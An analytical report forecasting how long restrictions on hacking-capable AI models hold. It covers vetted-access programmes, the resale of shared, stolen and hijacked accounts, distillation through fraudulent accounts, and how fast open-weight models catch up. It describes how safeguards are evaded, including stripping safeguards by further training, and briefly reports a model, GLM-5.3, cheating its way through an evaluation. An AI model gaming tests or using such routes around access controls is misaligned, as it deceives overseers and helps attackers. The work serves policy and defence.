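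The profit motive can favour either wide or narrow access, so the events just before a company widened access can help explain its decision. OpenAI announced its April expansion a week after Anthropic unveiled Mythos, and Willison saw GPT-5.4-Cyber as an answer to it. Competition probably affected the timing, though OpenAI had started its programme two months earlier. Competition may also have influenced Anthropic, which released Fable 5 one week after describing the necessary safeguards as unbuilt. In its favour, Anthropic kept customers' data for 30 days to help it catch jailbreaks, a policy it said hurt its dealings with customers. For forecasting, the direction of change matters more than the motive. Both companies have said they expect to admit more people, and commercial pressure makes it more likely that they will.

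### The case for a broad gate and for a narrow one

OpenAI argues for admitting as many legitimate defenders as possible. In its April announcement, it said defenders could not wait because existing models could already help find vulnerabilities and attackers were experimenting with AI. It considered it impractical and inappropriate for a company to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, and preferred objective criteria such as identity checks, which it could increasingly automate. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers", according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*.

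Anthropic argued for starting narrowly because a small number of organisations maintain software that almost everyone depends on. Repairing that software first protects people who never get access to the model. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack on any one of them could affect more than 100 million people. A small group is also easier to vet and monitor, at least in principle.

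Each argument has a weak point. An automated identity check that admits thousands of people will admit some dishonest ones. A narrow gate leaves out many defenders who need help. Anthropic itself expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

Part of the disagreement came from differences between the models. OpenAI did not intend GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than the public GPT-5.5, so a misused account would mostly have let an attacker avoid some refusals. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview was far ahead of the company's other models at launch. Letting in the wrong person would have done more harm, which made tight restrictions easier to defend in April than in October. By October the two programmes looked much alike, with identity checks for individuals at the lower levels and a small,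 closely vetted group at the top. OpenAI had never opened its top level to everyone.

With access limited to a narrow group, Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic considers this an undercount because it surveyed only some partners. In June it said that verifying, reporting and patching flaws had become the bottleneck, rather than finding them. On 8 October, when it launched a programme for defenders of critical infrastructure, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had not yet reduced the risk of cyberattack enough.

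Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, looked at 300 published flaws that Anthropic or its Glasswing partners had discovered. Attackers had exploited two of them, according to The Hacker News. That could mean repairs usually came in time, or that most of the flaws would have been little use to attackers anyway. Telling these apart would require records of when users installed each fix, as well as when the vendor published it.

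## Estimating leakage through shared, stolen and resold accounts

Vetting a customer protects a hosted model only while that customer alone uses the account. Account holders can share logins, thieves can steal them, and dealers can resell them. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary accounts, which provide the same model and safeguards available to the public. It shows how fast a resale market forms and what access costs there, but we can learn much less from it about vetted accounts, which are harder to get and more useful to an attacker.

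### Transfer stations

Anthropic and OpenAI bar customers in China, and a resale trade has developed to serve them. The companies exclude people by location rather than profession, but they rely on the same kind of account checks.

*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, May 2026) describes the resellers, known as transfer stations. Suppliers gather accounts, along with the phone numbers and payment cards that accounts require. The transfer station forwards a customer's request through one of those accounts and returns the answer. The buyers include programmers, students, professors, companies and smaller resellers. Hardly anyone runs the whole chain, so when an AI company shuts down one transfer station, the suppliers and customers remain available to the next.

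The resale trade is quite open. Feldman's *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Beijing office building where about six tenants sell access to Claude and ChatGPT, advertising on public websites and taking payment in yuan. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* attributes the count of six among roughly 30 tenants to one occupant of the building.

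AI companies charge software developers by the token, a short piece of text. Transfer stations usually charge one yuan, about 15 cents, for a dollar's worth of tokens. Qian puts the usual discount at 70% to 90%, with some sellers charging as little as 5% of the official price. Customers excluded by the rule are therefore paying less than those it admits.

Tighter rules have had little visible effect on the price of resold access. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies with majority Chinese ownership wherever they operate, and in April 2026 it began asking some users for a photo ID and a live selfie. Qian still found access at about 10% of list price after both changes, and in October a ZDNet Korea column by 안 (2026), *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓*, gave the same figure. If the checks had made accounts scarce, the price should have risen, but the ID checks covered only some users, and a seller short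 of accounts can supply a worse model at the old price.

### Why such a low price can pay

Suppliers often pay much less than list price. They collect free trial credits, buy other people's unused allowances and use education and start-up discounts. They also divide flat-rate subscriptions among several users, because a $200 monthly plan can provide far more use than $200 would buy by the token. Okta, which makes login software, found one service running on $100 promotional credits from Amazon's cloud business. A configuration error revealed that the service had nearly 900 active users (Kirk, 2026, *Inside the underground market for AI access*).

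Other suppliers pay nothing because they use stolen cards or accounts. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Willison, 2026) summarises an investigation that also found resellers sending requests through companies' unprotected customer-support chatbots. Qian could not establish how much of the supply is stolen.

A transfer station can also save money by passing requests to a cheaper model, or charge for more tokens than the customer used. It can keep a copy of every question and answer as well. Records of skilled programmers working with Claude are useful for training other models, and several Chinese developers have said that the real profit comes from this data. Qian could not verify that transfer stations systematically sell it.

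### Stolen logins

Stolen accounts sell for even less. IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026) reports that Google's researchers found dark-web sellers offering access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%. At the largest discount, a $200 monthly subscription would cost $6. The article relays a 26 September Financial Times interview with John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group.

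Google Threat Intelligence Group published its findings on 2 November in *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026). *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes a case in which a reseller offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month while a victim company's bill reached almost $1 million. Covering that bill would have taken about 16,000 monthly subscriptions. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that some groups have begun to specialize in breaking in and others in running the resale.

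Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has handled cases in which thieves were using accidentally exposed credentials in a transfer station within minutes. In one of Google's cases, attackers made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, an average of at least 17 a second.

### What the buyer really gets

Resellers do not always provide the model they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the German information security centre CISPA, identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in the code of 187 research papers, then tested three popular ones in depth. The researchers sent a fixed set of questions to eight models from each reseller and compared the answers with those of known models. Of the 24 services, 11 (46%) failed this identity test. On services whose models the researchers knew, the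 test wrongly flagged 3% of the honest ones and missed 5% of the dishonest ones.

The versions of GPT-5 sold by two resellers answered like a small open-weight Chinese model. But a failure did not always mean a worse model, since two resellers apparently answered requests for Gemini 2.0 Flash with the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The study's best-known result comes from a medical exam. Google's official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82%, while the resellers' versions averaged about 37%, so their buyers lost much of the model's ability. Qian cites the gap as evidence of model swapping, but all three resellers' versions passed the identity test as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers used the real model but cut back the reasoning it does before answering, which would save money.

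A newer test included some resellers that appeared genuine. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) bought access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 from 20 resellers with English-language websites, whereas Qian studied the Chinese market. The team compared the resellers' answers to factual questions with the official models' answers. Seven of the ten discount resellers differed noticeably on at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. With so few resellers, a gap that large could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

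The differences varied widely in size. One discount reseller's Opus 5 answered 41% of the questions correctly, against 100% for the official model, while another's Astra answered 94% correctly, against 99%. Of the three discount resellers that passed, one passed a retest 11 to 18 days later, another failed its retest, and the researchers did not retest the third. The test also misses some cheating. In simulations where a reseller sent a quarter of its Astra requests to OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6 Luna, the test flagged the reseller only 4% of the time.

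Discounts can also be misleading. Five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for the same request. If a reseller charges 10% of the official rate but counts a 1,000-token question as 5,200 tokens, the customer pays 52% of the official price.

For these reasons, a forecaster should not count every advertised account as a leak of the named model. Based on the CISPA figures, a reasonable first guess is that roughly half are genuine, though the true share could be much higher or lower. A buyer who reaches the real model through an ordinary account still faces its usual refusals.

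### Accounts used to train rival models

Some buyers want a model's answers as training material. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic based these attributions mainly on technical records of the requests, and used the findings to argue for restrictions on chip exports, which it already supported.

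One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It mixed the AI companies' requests with those of unrelated customers, so the 20,000 accounts should not all be counted as used to train rival models. The 16 million exchanges average fewer than 700 per account, which may not look unusual for a busy programmer. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, which works out to at least 3,400 exchanges per account.

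The scale has probably grown since. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* reports 151 million training queries for Alibaba alone.

Anthropic also reported that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. An excluded company that already has working accounts can therefore start using a new public model within a day.

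### How long a ban lasts

Qian estimates that suppliers can replace a banned account within hours. She does not report a measurement, but Anthropic also found that a new account replaced each one it banned, and some sellers Google observed promise a free replacement login. Four of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues identified had closed by the time the study came out, but the trade continued.

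The effect of banning accounts depends on how quickly the company finds them compared with how quickly sellers replace them. If an account works for time $T$ before the ban and a replacement takes time $R$, the seller has a working account for this share of the time:

$$\frac{T}{T + R}$$

Suppose a seller needs six hours to replace a closed account. If the company takes a week to find each account, the seller has access 97% of the time. That falls to 80% if the company takes a day and 14% if it takes an hour. A seller with many accounts can hide the gaps from customers, but the total volume available still falls.

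Vetted accounts should be much harder to replace. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team Access applications in about two weeks, so someone who had to reapply under a new name would be without access for about that long. If each account also lasted two weeks before a ban, they would have access only half the time. A thief wouldn't have to apply, but would have to find another vetted customer whose account they could steal.

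### Evidence about vetted accounts

Two published cases are evidence about whether people share or sell vetted access. In one, the April incident, a contractor's access let a private chat group use Mythos Preview, so lending does happen.

The other is a remark in Anthropic's February post, which names security research programmes, education accounts and start-up programmes as the routes people most often exploited to open fraudulent accounts. So people were already using schemes for security researchers to get access before Project Glasswing began. But Anthropic did not say how many accounts came through those programmes, whether they had fewer refusals than ordinary accounts, or whether anyone resold them.

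Neither Qian nor Kirk quotes a price for a vetted account, and it would be wrong to apply the ordinary market's figures. The company knows who holds each vetted account, and a security professional caught lending one could lose their access and perhaps their job, so deliberate sales should be rarer. But buyers would probably pay much more for vetted accounts, which gives thieves a reason to target them.

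Thieves may also steal professional-only access by accident. Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, reports that a seller on a criminal forum offers an automated hacking tool that runs on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use an account. If one of those keys belonged to a company with Red Team Access, the AI model would refuse few of the tool's requests.

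Demand for these accounts may be weaker than it looks. The same research found forum users increasingly discussing open-weight models, which nobody monitors and which don't require a stolen account. A criminal satisfied with one of those models has little reason to pay for a vetted login.

### What stricter security should change

Stronger login checks make it harder to steal a password or to open accounts in bulk. Kirk had not seen passkeys, a type of login that resists phishing, in any of the sign-up fraud campaigns Okta tracks. But a thief may be able to skip the login by copying the session token that a website gives a user's browser to keep them logged in. Okta examined stolen data, released in August, from 5,871 infected computers and found thousands of valid session tokens for large technology and AI companies.

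Besides short-lived keys, Unit 42 recommends that companies accept requests only from their own networks and set spending limits, which reduce what a thief can do before anyone notices.

Monitoring shortens the time before a ban. Ordinary accounts resold through a transfer station are hard to monitor because the AI company sees the station's address and a mixture of many customers' requests. Vetted accounts should be easier to monitor because there are fewer of them and the company knows what work each holder said they would do. For example, a hospital's security team that suddenly started probing banks would stand out.

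None of these measures is likely to catch a consultant who runs a few requests for a friend from their own computer and login.

### Turning this into a number

A forecast of leakage through accounts needs the time to first misuse, the share of accounts affected and the volume of use they provide.

The first two follow from the number of people with access, $N$, each person's chance $h$ of leaking access in a year, and the time $T$ in years before the company notices a leak. If leaks are independent, they occur at a rate of $Nh$ a year, and the median wait for the first leak is $0.693/(Nh)$ years. At any moment, the expected number of leaking accounts is $NhT$, the expected share of accounts leaking is $hT$, and the chance that at least one account is leaking is $1 - e^{-NhT}$.

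The table applies this to 5,000 people, about the number who would have access if every Glasswing organisation filled its 25 places. The leak rates are hypothetical.

| Chance that one person leaks access in a year | Median time to first leak | Chance a leaked account is open, if detection takes 14 days | The same, if detection takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 17 months | 2% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 51 days | 17% | 1% |
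| 1% | 5 days | 85% | 13% |

Faster detection does not delay the first leak, but it makes a steady supply much less likely. In the middle row, cutting detection time from 14 days to one lowers the chance that an outsider has a working account from 17% to about 1%. Better login security changes $h$ instead, so it affects every column.

The leak rate is very uncertain. If the April incident were the only leak from the Mythos programme in the 242 days to 5 December, the estimated rate would be 1.5 a year. But with only one event, the 95% interval runs from about one leak in 26 years to more than eight a year. The true rate is probably higher than the estimate, because careful theft or discreet sharing may never be discovered. It should also have risen as Anthropic admitted more people. The one known leak happened on the first day, which suggests that the launch is a risky time, when curiosity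 is highest and the rules are new.

Suppose an outsider gets access to a vetted account that allows 1,000 requests a day, and the company takes 14 days to notice. The outsider can make 14,000 requests, which could be enough to find a flaw in one program but is less than a tenth of what DeepSeek collected in the smallest of the three distillation campaigns. One such leak could defeat a restriction meant to stop a single dangerous use, but not one meant to stop rivals from copying the model.

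For resold access, the forecaster should also multiply the volume by the share of sellers who supply the real model, since a seller can put any label on a cheap one. The same applies to any future advertisements for vetted accounts. An advertised price would be the first sign of a steady supply, but someone authorised to do so would need to make a test purchase to check that the model is real.

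## Estimating when an unrestricted model catches up

Once people can download a model that does the same job as a restricted one, tighter vetting and faster bans no longer keep the ability from anyone willing to use the downloadable one. The catch-up lag is the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that performs as well.

### Measuring the lag

The lag can be measured as the time between the release of a restricted model and the release of the first open-weight model that scores as well on a test of the restricted ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, starts instead from the day an open-weight model's weights became public and finds the first closed model that had already reached its score on a general index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026.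 Its predecessor, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind at release, and Amazon's Ergo was 175.

Working backwards from an open-weight model's score can overstate how long a particular earlier model stayed ahead, because another open-weight model may have matched it sooner. Ergo scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached in June. But Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored 337 a month before Ergo came out, so Fable 5's lead over open-weight models lasted 148 days at most.

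The index also leaves out closed models that the public cannot use. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview restricted for 63 days before it released Fable 5, a public model of the same class. A lag measured from the public release excludes those 63 days, which are part of the delay the restriction created.

A lag also grows every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, although the model had not changed. The lag on the day the weights are released is the right figure for forecasting how long a restriction will last.

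### The 2026 measurements

The most detailed figures on hacking come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight and closed models on 70 short tasks, ranging from exercises for technical novices to problems that need deep expertise. AISI also had the models carry out whole attacks on simulated networks by themselves. The main network has about 20 computers, and attacking it involves 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

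On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. On the main network it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks. A model may also stall halfway through a network because it can't follow a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill. The networks had no active defenders, so succeeding on them doesn't show that a model could break into a well-guarded company.

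*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses different tests and also puts the model's hacking ability level with that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 131 days earlier. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and switched off the filters around the closed models so that refusals would not lower those models' scores.

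The research group Epoch AI measures general ability with an index that combines many tests, and has built a similar index for hacking.

| Who measured, and when | Ability | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Hacking | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
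| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's two rows suggest that the gap narrowed between 2025 and 2026. Epoch AI's October figure (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*) seems to show it widening again, but part of the difference may come from the date Epoch AI counted from. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say that GLM-5.3 scores about the same as the top closed models did 6 to 7 months before 23 October. Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights eight weeks before that date. Counted from the release of the weights, the lag would be four to five months, which fits AISI's range.

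Measurements conflict on whether hacking ability lags more than general ability. Epoch AI found a longer lag for hacking, and CAISI found a shorter one.

### Choosing the test

A general index can be a very poor guide to a particular skill. Kimi K3 was only about three months behind on Raschka's index. But when NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, asked it to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never managed to run its own code on the target. The strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. A forecaster who relied on the general index would have concluded that the restriction on hacking models was no longer effective, when Kimi K3 was still a poor substitute for them.

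The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a reason. The US government's science adviser has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. If most of those answers concerned general knowledge and programming, Kimi K3 would have learned little about exploits from them. The accusation is unproven, but the explanation would fit the fact that Anthropic filters hacking requests out of Fable.

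Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models* compared results on public and private tests and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. For example, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on a private CAISI programming test, the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

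Other errors make the gap look wider than it is. A tester who uses an outside company to host an open-weight model may get a degraded version. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not try to get the best performance out of them.

Cheating is another problem. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers tests by the security company Irregular. GLM-5.3 completed multistage attacks, but it broke its instructions in a separate evaluation.

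*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark is a product of its era, so applying the same set to old and new models is a mistake. An early test soon becomes too easy, and every good model scores near the top. A fair comparison uses a test that still separated the best models when the restriction began.

### Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic opened only to selected defenders on 7 April 2026, is a good case for the method. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai wanted two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, and gave selected security partners early access in the meantime. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) reports that subscribers to Z.ai's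 coding service could already use the hosted model. The weights became public on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). That was 143 days after Mythos Preview launched.

Z.ai's own page for the model, *GLM-5.3*, gives these scores:

| Test | What the model must do | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Crash a program, given a description of its flaw | 84.5% | 83.8% |
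| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, 2 hours | Use known flaws to run its own code | 105 tasks | 181 tasks |
| ExploitGym, 6 hours | The same | 130 tasks | 247 tasks |

The exploitation scores that Z.ai labels "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)" are probably those of Mythos 5, which is the same Anthropic model without its filters. The label ought to mean that a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered any request the filters caught, but the scores are about twice those of Opus 4.8. SiliconANGLE also calls the model Mythos 5.

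On these scores, the restriction had ended for finding flaws and still held for exploiting them. Both halves of that need some care.

The lead on CyberGym is about ten tasks out of 1,507 in a single run, effectively a tie. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes the test as close to its practical ceiling, so equal scores on it are weak evidence of equal ability. The test also gives the model a description of the flaw, so it measures reproducing flaws more than finding them. Z.ai's report that GLM-5.3 had found more than 2,400 flaws in 269 software projects is better evidence. The ability to find flaws may not have been very exclusive even in April. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that Mythos Preview beat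 earlier AI tools.

The gap on exploitation is much larger. GLM-5.3 solved fewer ExploitGym tasks in six hours than Mythos 5 did in two. But Mythos 5 is the June successor to Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic restricted in April, and GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with that earlier model on ExploitBench. Z.ai measured GLM-5.3 at 54.4%, and CAISI measured Mythos Preview at 57.2%. GLM-5.3 was probably still somewhat behind, because the two testers used different settings and Z.ai's score for GLM-5.2 was three points higher than CAISI's.

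Being behind may not matter to an attacker who needs only one working exploit. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself and that its safeguards failed between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued that restricting Mythos was right, so it has reason to stress the danger, but Epoch AI's work points the same way. Its *Open-weight models* lists an October study in which GLM-5.3 worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model produced working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each, so for that purpose it was an adequate substitute for a more capable model.

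AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the earlier ones. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held since July.

| Possible end of the Mythos Preview restriction | Date in 2026 | Days after launch |
|---|---|---|
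| Subscribers can use GLM-5.3 as a hosted model | 14 August | 129 |
| Anyone can download GLM-5.3 | 28 August | 143 |
| Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, level with Mythos 5 on simulated networks | 4 November | 211 |

Defenders with access to Mythos Preview therefore had a lead of about five to seven months over attackers who had to wait for an open-weight model. This was shorter than Anthropic expected. In June it had forecast that many other companies would take 6 to 12 months to match Mythos, but on 29 September Fasano and colleagues wrote that such models had arrived. Although the forecast was about many companies and only two had matched Mythos by November, one is enough to end a restriction.

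### Further training of a public model

A forecaster who waits for an open-weight model to match the restricted one may recognise too late that the restriction is losing its effect, because people can train a public model further. For example, GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every improvement to further training. Between 16 June, when Z.ai released GLM-5.2, and 14 August, the ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, and the number of ExploitGym tasks solved in two hours rose from 29 to 105. Z.ai wrote that the hacking ability had developed faster than it expected, though Axios reports that the company had deliberately let the model practise security tasks.

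Z.ai has computers, staff and training exercises that few outsiders can match, so a hobbyist would not repeat this in two months. A well-funded criminal group or a government might manage part of it, starting from a free model. By early December, Hugging Face, which hosts the weights, listed only three models fine-tuned from GLM-5.3. Three is a minimum, because anyone who wanted a better hacking model for their own use would have no reason to publish it there.

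Further training can remove a downloaded model's safeguards as well as improve its capabilities. An open-weight model that comes within a few months of the restricted one is therefore a warning sign, because a single group could then close the gap with its own training, without any public release to show when it happened.

### Removing dangerous material from training data

A developer that wants to publish weights can try to train the model without the dangerous ability. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, then tried to teach the models the missing material. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand, and their other abilities did not suffer.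 But they could still use dangerous information supplied during use, and they were much smaller than GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters.

Moonshot tried something similar with a leading model. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Kimi K3 had scored 33% on the same test.

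Kimi K3's weights were due at the end of July, so the score rose by 48 points in a little over three months. At that pace, the 9.5-point loss equals about three weeks of progress. The true delay could be longer because scores tend to rise more slowly near the top of a test, but AISI still found the filtered model level with Mythos 5.

Filtering training data probably works better for biology than for hacking. Dangerous biology depends on specific facts, and a model that wasn't trained on them cannot easily work them out. Much of hacking is ordinary programming skill, which developers want their models to have.

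How long the protection lasts in practice depends mostly on other developers. Filtering Kimi K3.1 Pro delays the spread of an ability only until a less cautious company publishes an equally strong model, because nobody then has to undo the filtering. Z.ai took a different approach and trained GLM-5.3 on security exercises. *Deep Ignorance* measures an attacker's effort as 300 million tokens, and nobody has yet converted that into months for a large model.

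### Who can run a downloaded model

Hugging Face counted 410,074 downloads of GLM-5.3 in a month, but far fewer people can have run it. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up about 753 gigabytes of memory. KIberblick gives a minimum of 217 gigabytes, or little more than two bits per parameter. That must refer to a heavily compressed copy, which may perform worse. A high-end gaming card typically has 24 to 32 gigabytes. CAISI ran the similar GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips.

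This obstacle hinders a criminal business less than a teenager with a gaming computer, because the business can rent the machines or pay a company to host the model. At the developers' advertised prices, one of AISI's longest attempts at the simulated network would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A hosting company can still refuse customers, though it may not screen them carefully.

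The hardware limit weakens with time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best models' general ability within a year. This suggests that a model with Mythos Preview's general ability could run on a desktop around April 2027. Matching its hacking ability may take longer, because general progress doesn't always carry over to hacking.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that this debate was already irrelevant to everyday crime. He described a modestly skilled hacker in Addis Ababa who had used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies, and thought a model running on the hacker's own computer could now do as much. This is Uren's judgement, not a test result, but it is plausible for routine attacks, which never needed Mythos. Uren also accepted that attackers could not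 simply hand a whole campaign to an open-weight model, and the ability to run a whole campaign was the kind Anthropic was restricting.

### From a lag to a forecast

AISI's range of 4 to 7 months came from models older than Mythos Preview, so the Mythos case can test it. Counted from 7 April, the range implies a catch-up between 7 August and 7 November. GLM-5.3's weights appeared on 28 August and Kimi K3.1 Pro's on 4 November, both within that window. One success is weak support, but it is hard to think of a more difficult case. Epoch AI had estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Adding that lead to the usual lag would have given 11 to 14 months, which was far too long.

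The hazard of an open-weight model catching up is low at first and then rises, because rivals need time to train a model. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that one has caught up at 10% after three months, 50% after six and 80% after nine. These figures are judgements that fit the 2026 measurements but aren't derived from them. They imply a hazard of about 0.04 a month in the first three months, 0.20 in the next three and 0.31 in the last three. A constant hazard with the same six-month half-life would be 0.12 a month, which gives a 29% chance of catching up within three months, almost three times the forecaster's 10%.

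## Combining the routes into one estimate

A restriction can end in other ways besides an open-weight model catching up. To estimate how long a restriction will last, a forecaster can start with the range of times that similar restrictions have lasted, then assign a rate to each way the restriction could end and add the rates.

### The intervals in one table

| Kind | Restricted thing | End point | Time to reach it |
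|---|---|---|---|
| Substance | LSD | First known use outside medicine | About 8 years |
| Substance | MDMA | Open sale | About 6 years |
| Substance | OxyContin | First reports of abuse | About 4 years |
| Substance | Retatrutide | Online sale | At most 18 months |
| Substance | Methamphetamine ingredients, after a crackdown | Hospital admissions near their old level | 6 to 24 months |
| Substance | Smallpox stocks | Not reached | 42 years so far |
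| Substance | Nuclear material, against terrorists | Not reached | About 80 years so far |
| Knowledge | Secret software flaws (RAND) | Disclosure by an outsider | Median 5.1 years |
| Knowledge | GCHQ's work on public-key cryptography | Publication by independent discoverers | Just under 3 to almost 7 years |
| Knowledge | Basic bomb design | Reconstruction from public sources | At most 21 years |
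| Knowledge | H5N1 details | Publication with the board's agreement | 134 and 185 days |
| Knowledge | Botulinum sequence | Publication by government scientists | About 14 months |
| Copyable tool | EternalBlue | Public leak | About 5 years |
| Copyable tool | Cobalt Strike | Steady criminal supply | About 3 years |
| Copyable tool | Stable Diffusion and LLaMA weights | Public leak | About a week |
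| Copyable tool | AlphaFold 3 and GPT-2 weights | Copy built by outsiders | About 115 and 190 days |
| Hosted service | DALL-E 2 and GPT-3 | Rival product open to the public | 138 and about 425 days |
| Hosted service | Claude Mythos Preview | First unauthorised use | Same day |
| Hosted service | Claude Mythos Preview | Downloadable model of similar hacking ability | 143 to 211 days |

Medicines that people badly wanted were visibly used or sold outside the rules after 18 months to eight years. Findings that outsiders had to rediscover stayed secret for about three to seven years when several groups were close to them. When other scientists or health officials were waiting for a finding, it came out within four to 14 months.

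Copyable tools stayed restricted for anywhere from a week to five years. That range is too wide to use, but it narrows once the forecaster knows how many people hold the file. One agency kept EternalBlue to itself for about five years, while model weights sent to many researchers leaked in a week. Substitutes for hosted AI models appeared after 4.5 to 14 months.

Apart from the RAND figure, most of these ranges are probably too short for restrictions in general, because they come from well-known failures.

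### Adding the hazards

When several routes can end a restriction, it survives to time $t$ only if every route has failed up to then. If the routes are independent, the chances of surviving each one multiply. With constant hazards this gives

$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda_1 t} \times e^{-\lambda_2 t} \times \dots = e^{-(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots)t}$$

The total hazard is $\lambda = \lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots$, and the half-life is $\ln 2/\lambda$. The chance that route 1 ends the restriction is $\lambda_1/\lambda$.

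Forecasters seldom start with hazards, but they can convert other estimates into them. A median of $m$ years corresponds to a hazard of $\ln 2/m$, and a yearly chance $p$ corresponds to a hazard of $-\ln(1-p)$.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI company offers a hacking model only to vetted users. The end point is general availability, the first day anyone can use that ability without vetting, through either the company's own model or an equally good one. The inputs below are illustrative.

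| Route | Assumption | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes an equal open-weight model | Median of 6 months | 1.386 |
| The developer opens the model | Median of 12 months | 0.693 |
| Someone steals the weights | 5% chance a year | 0.051 |
| Total | | 2.13 |

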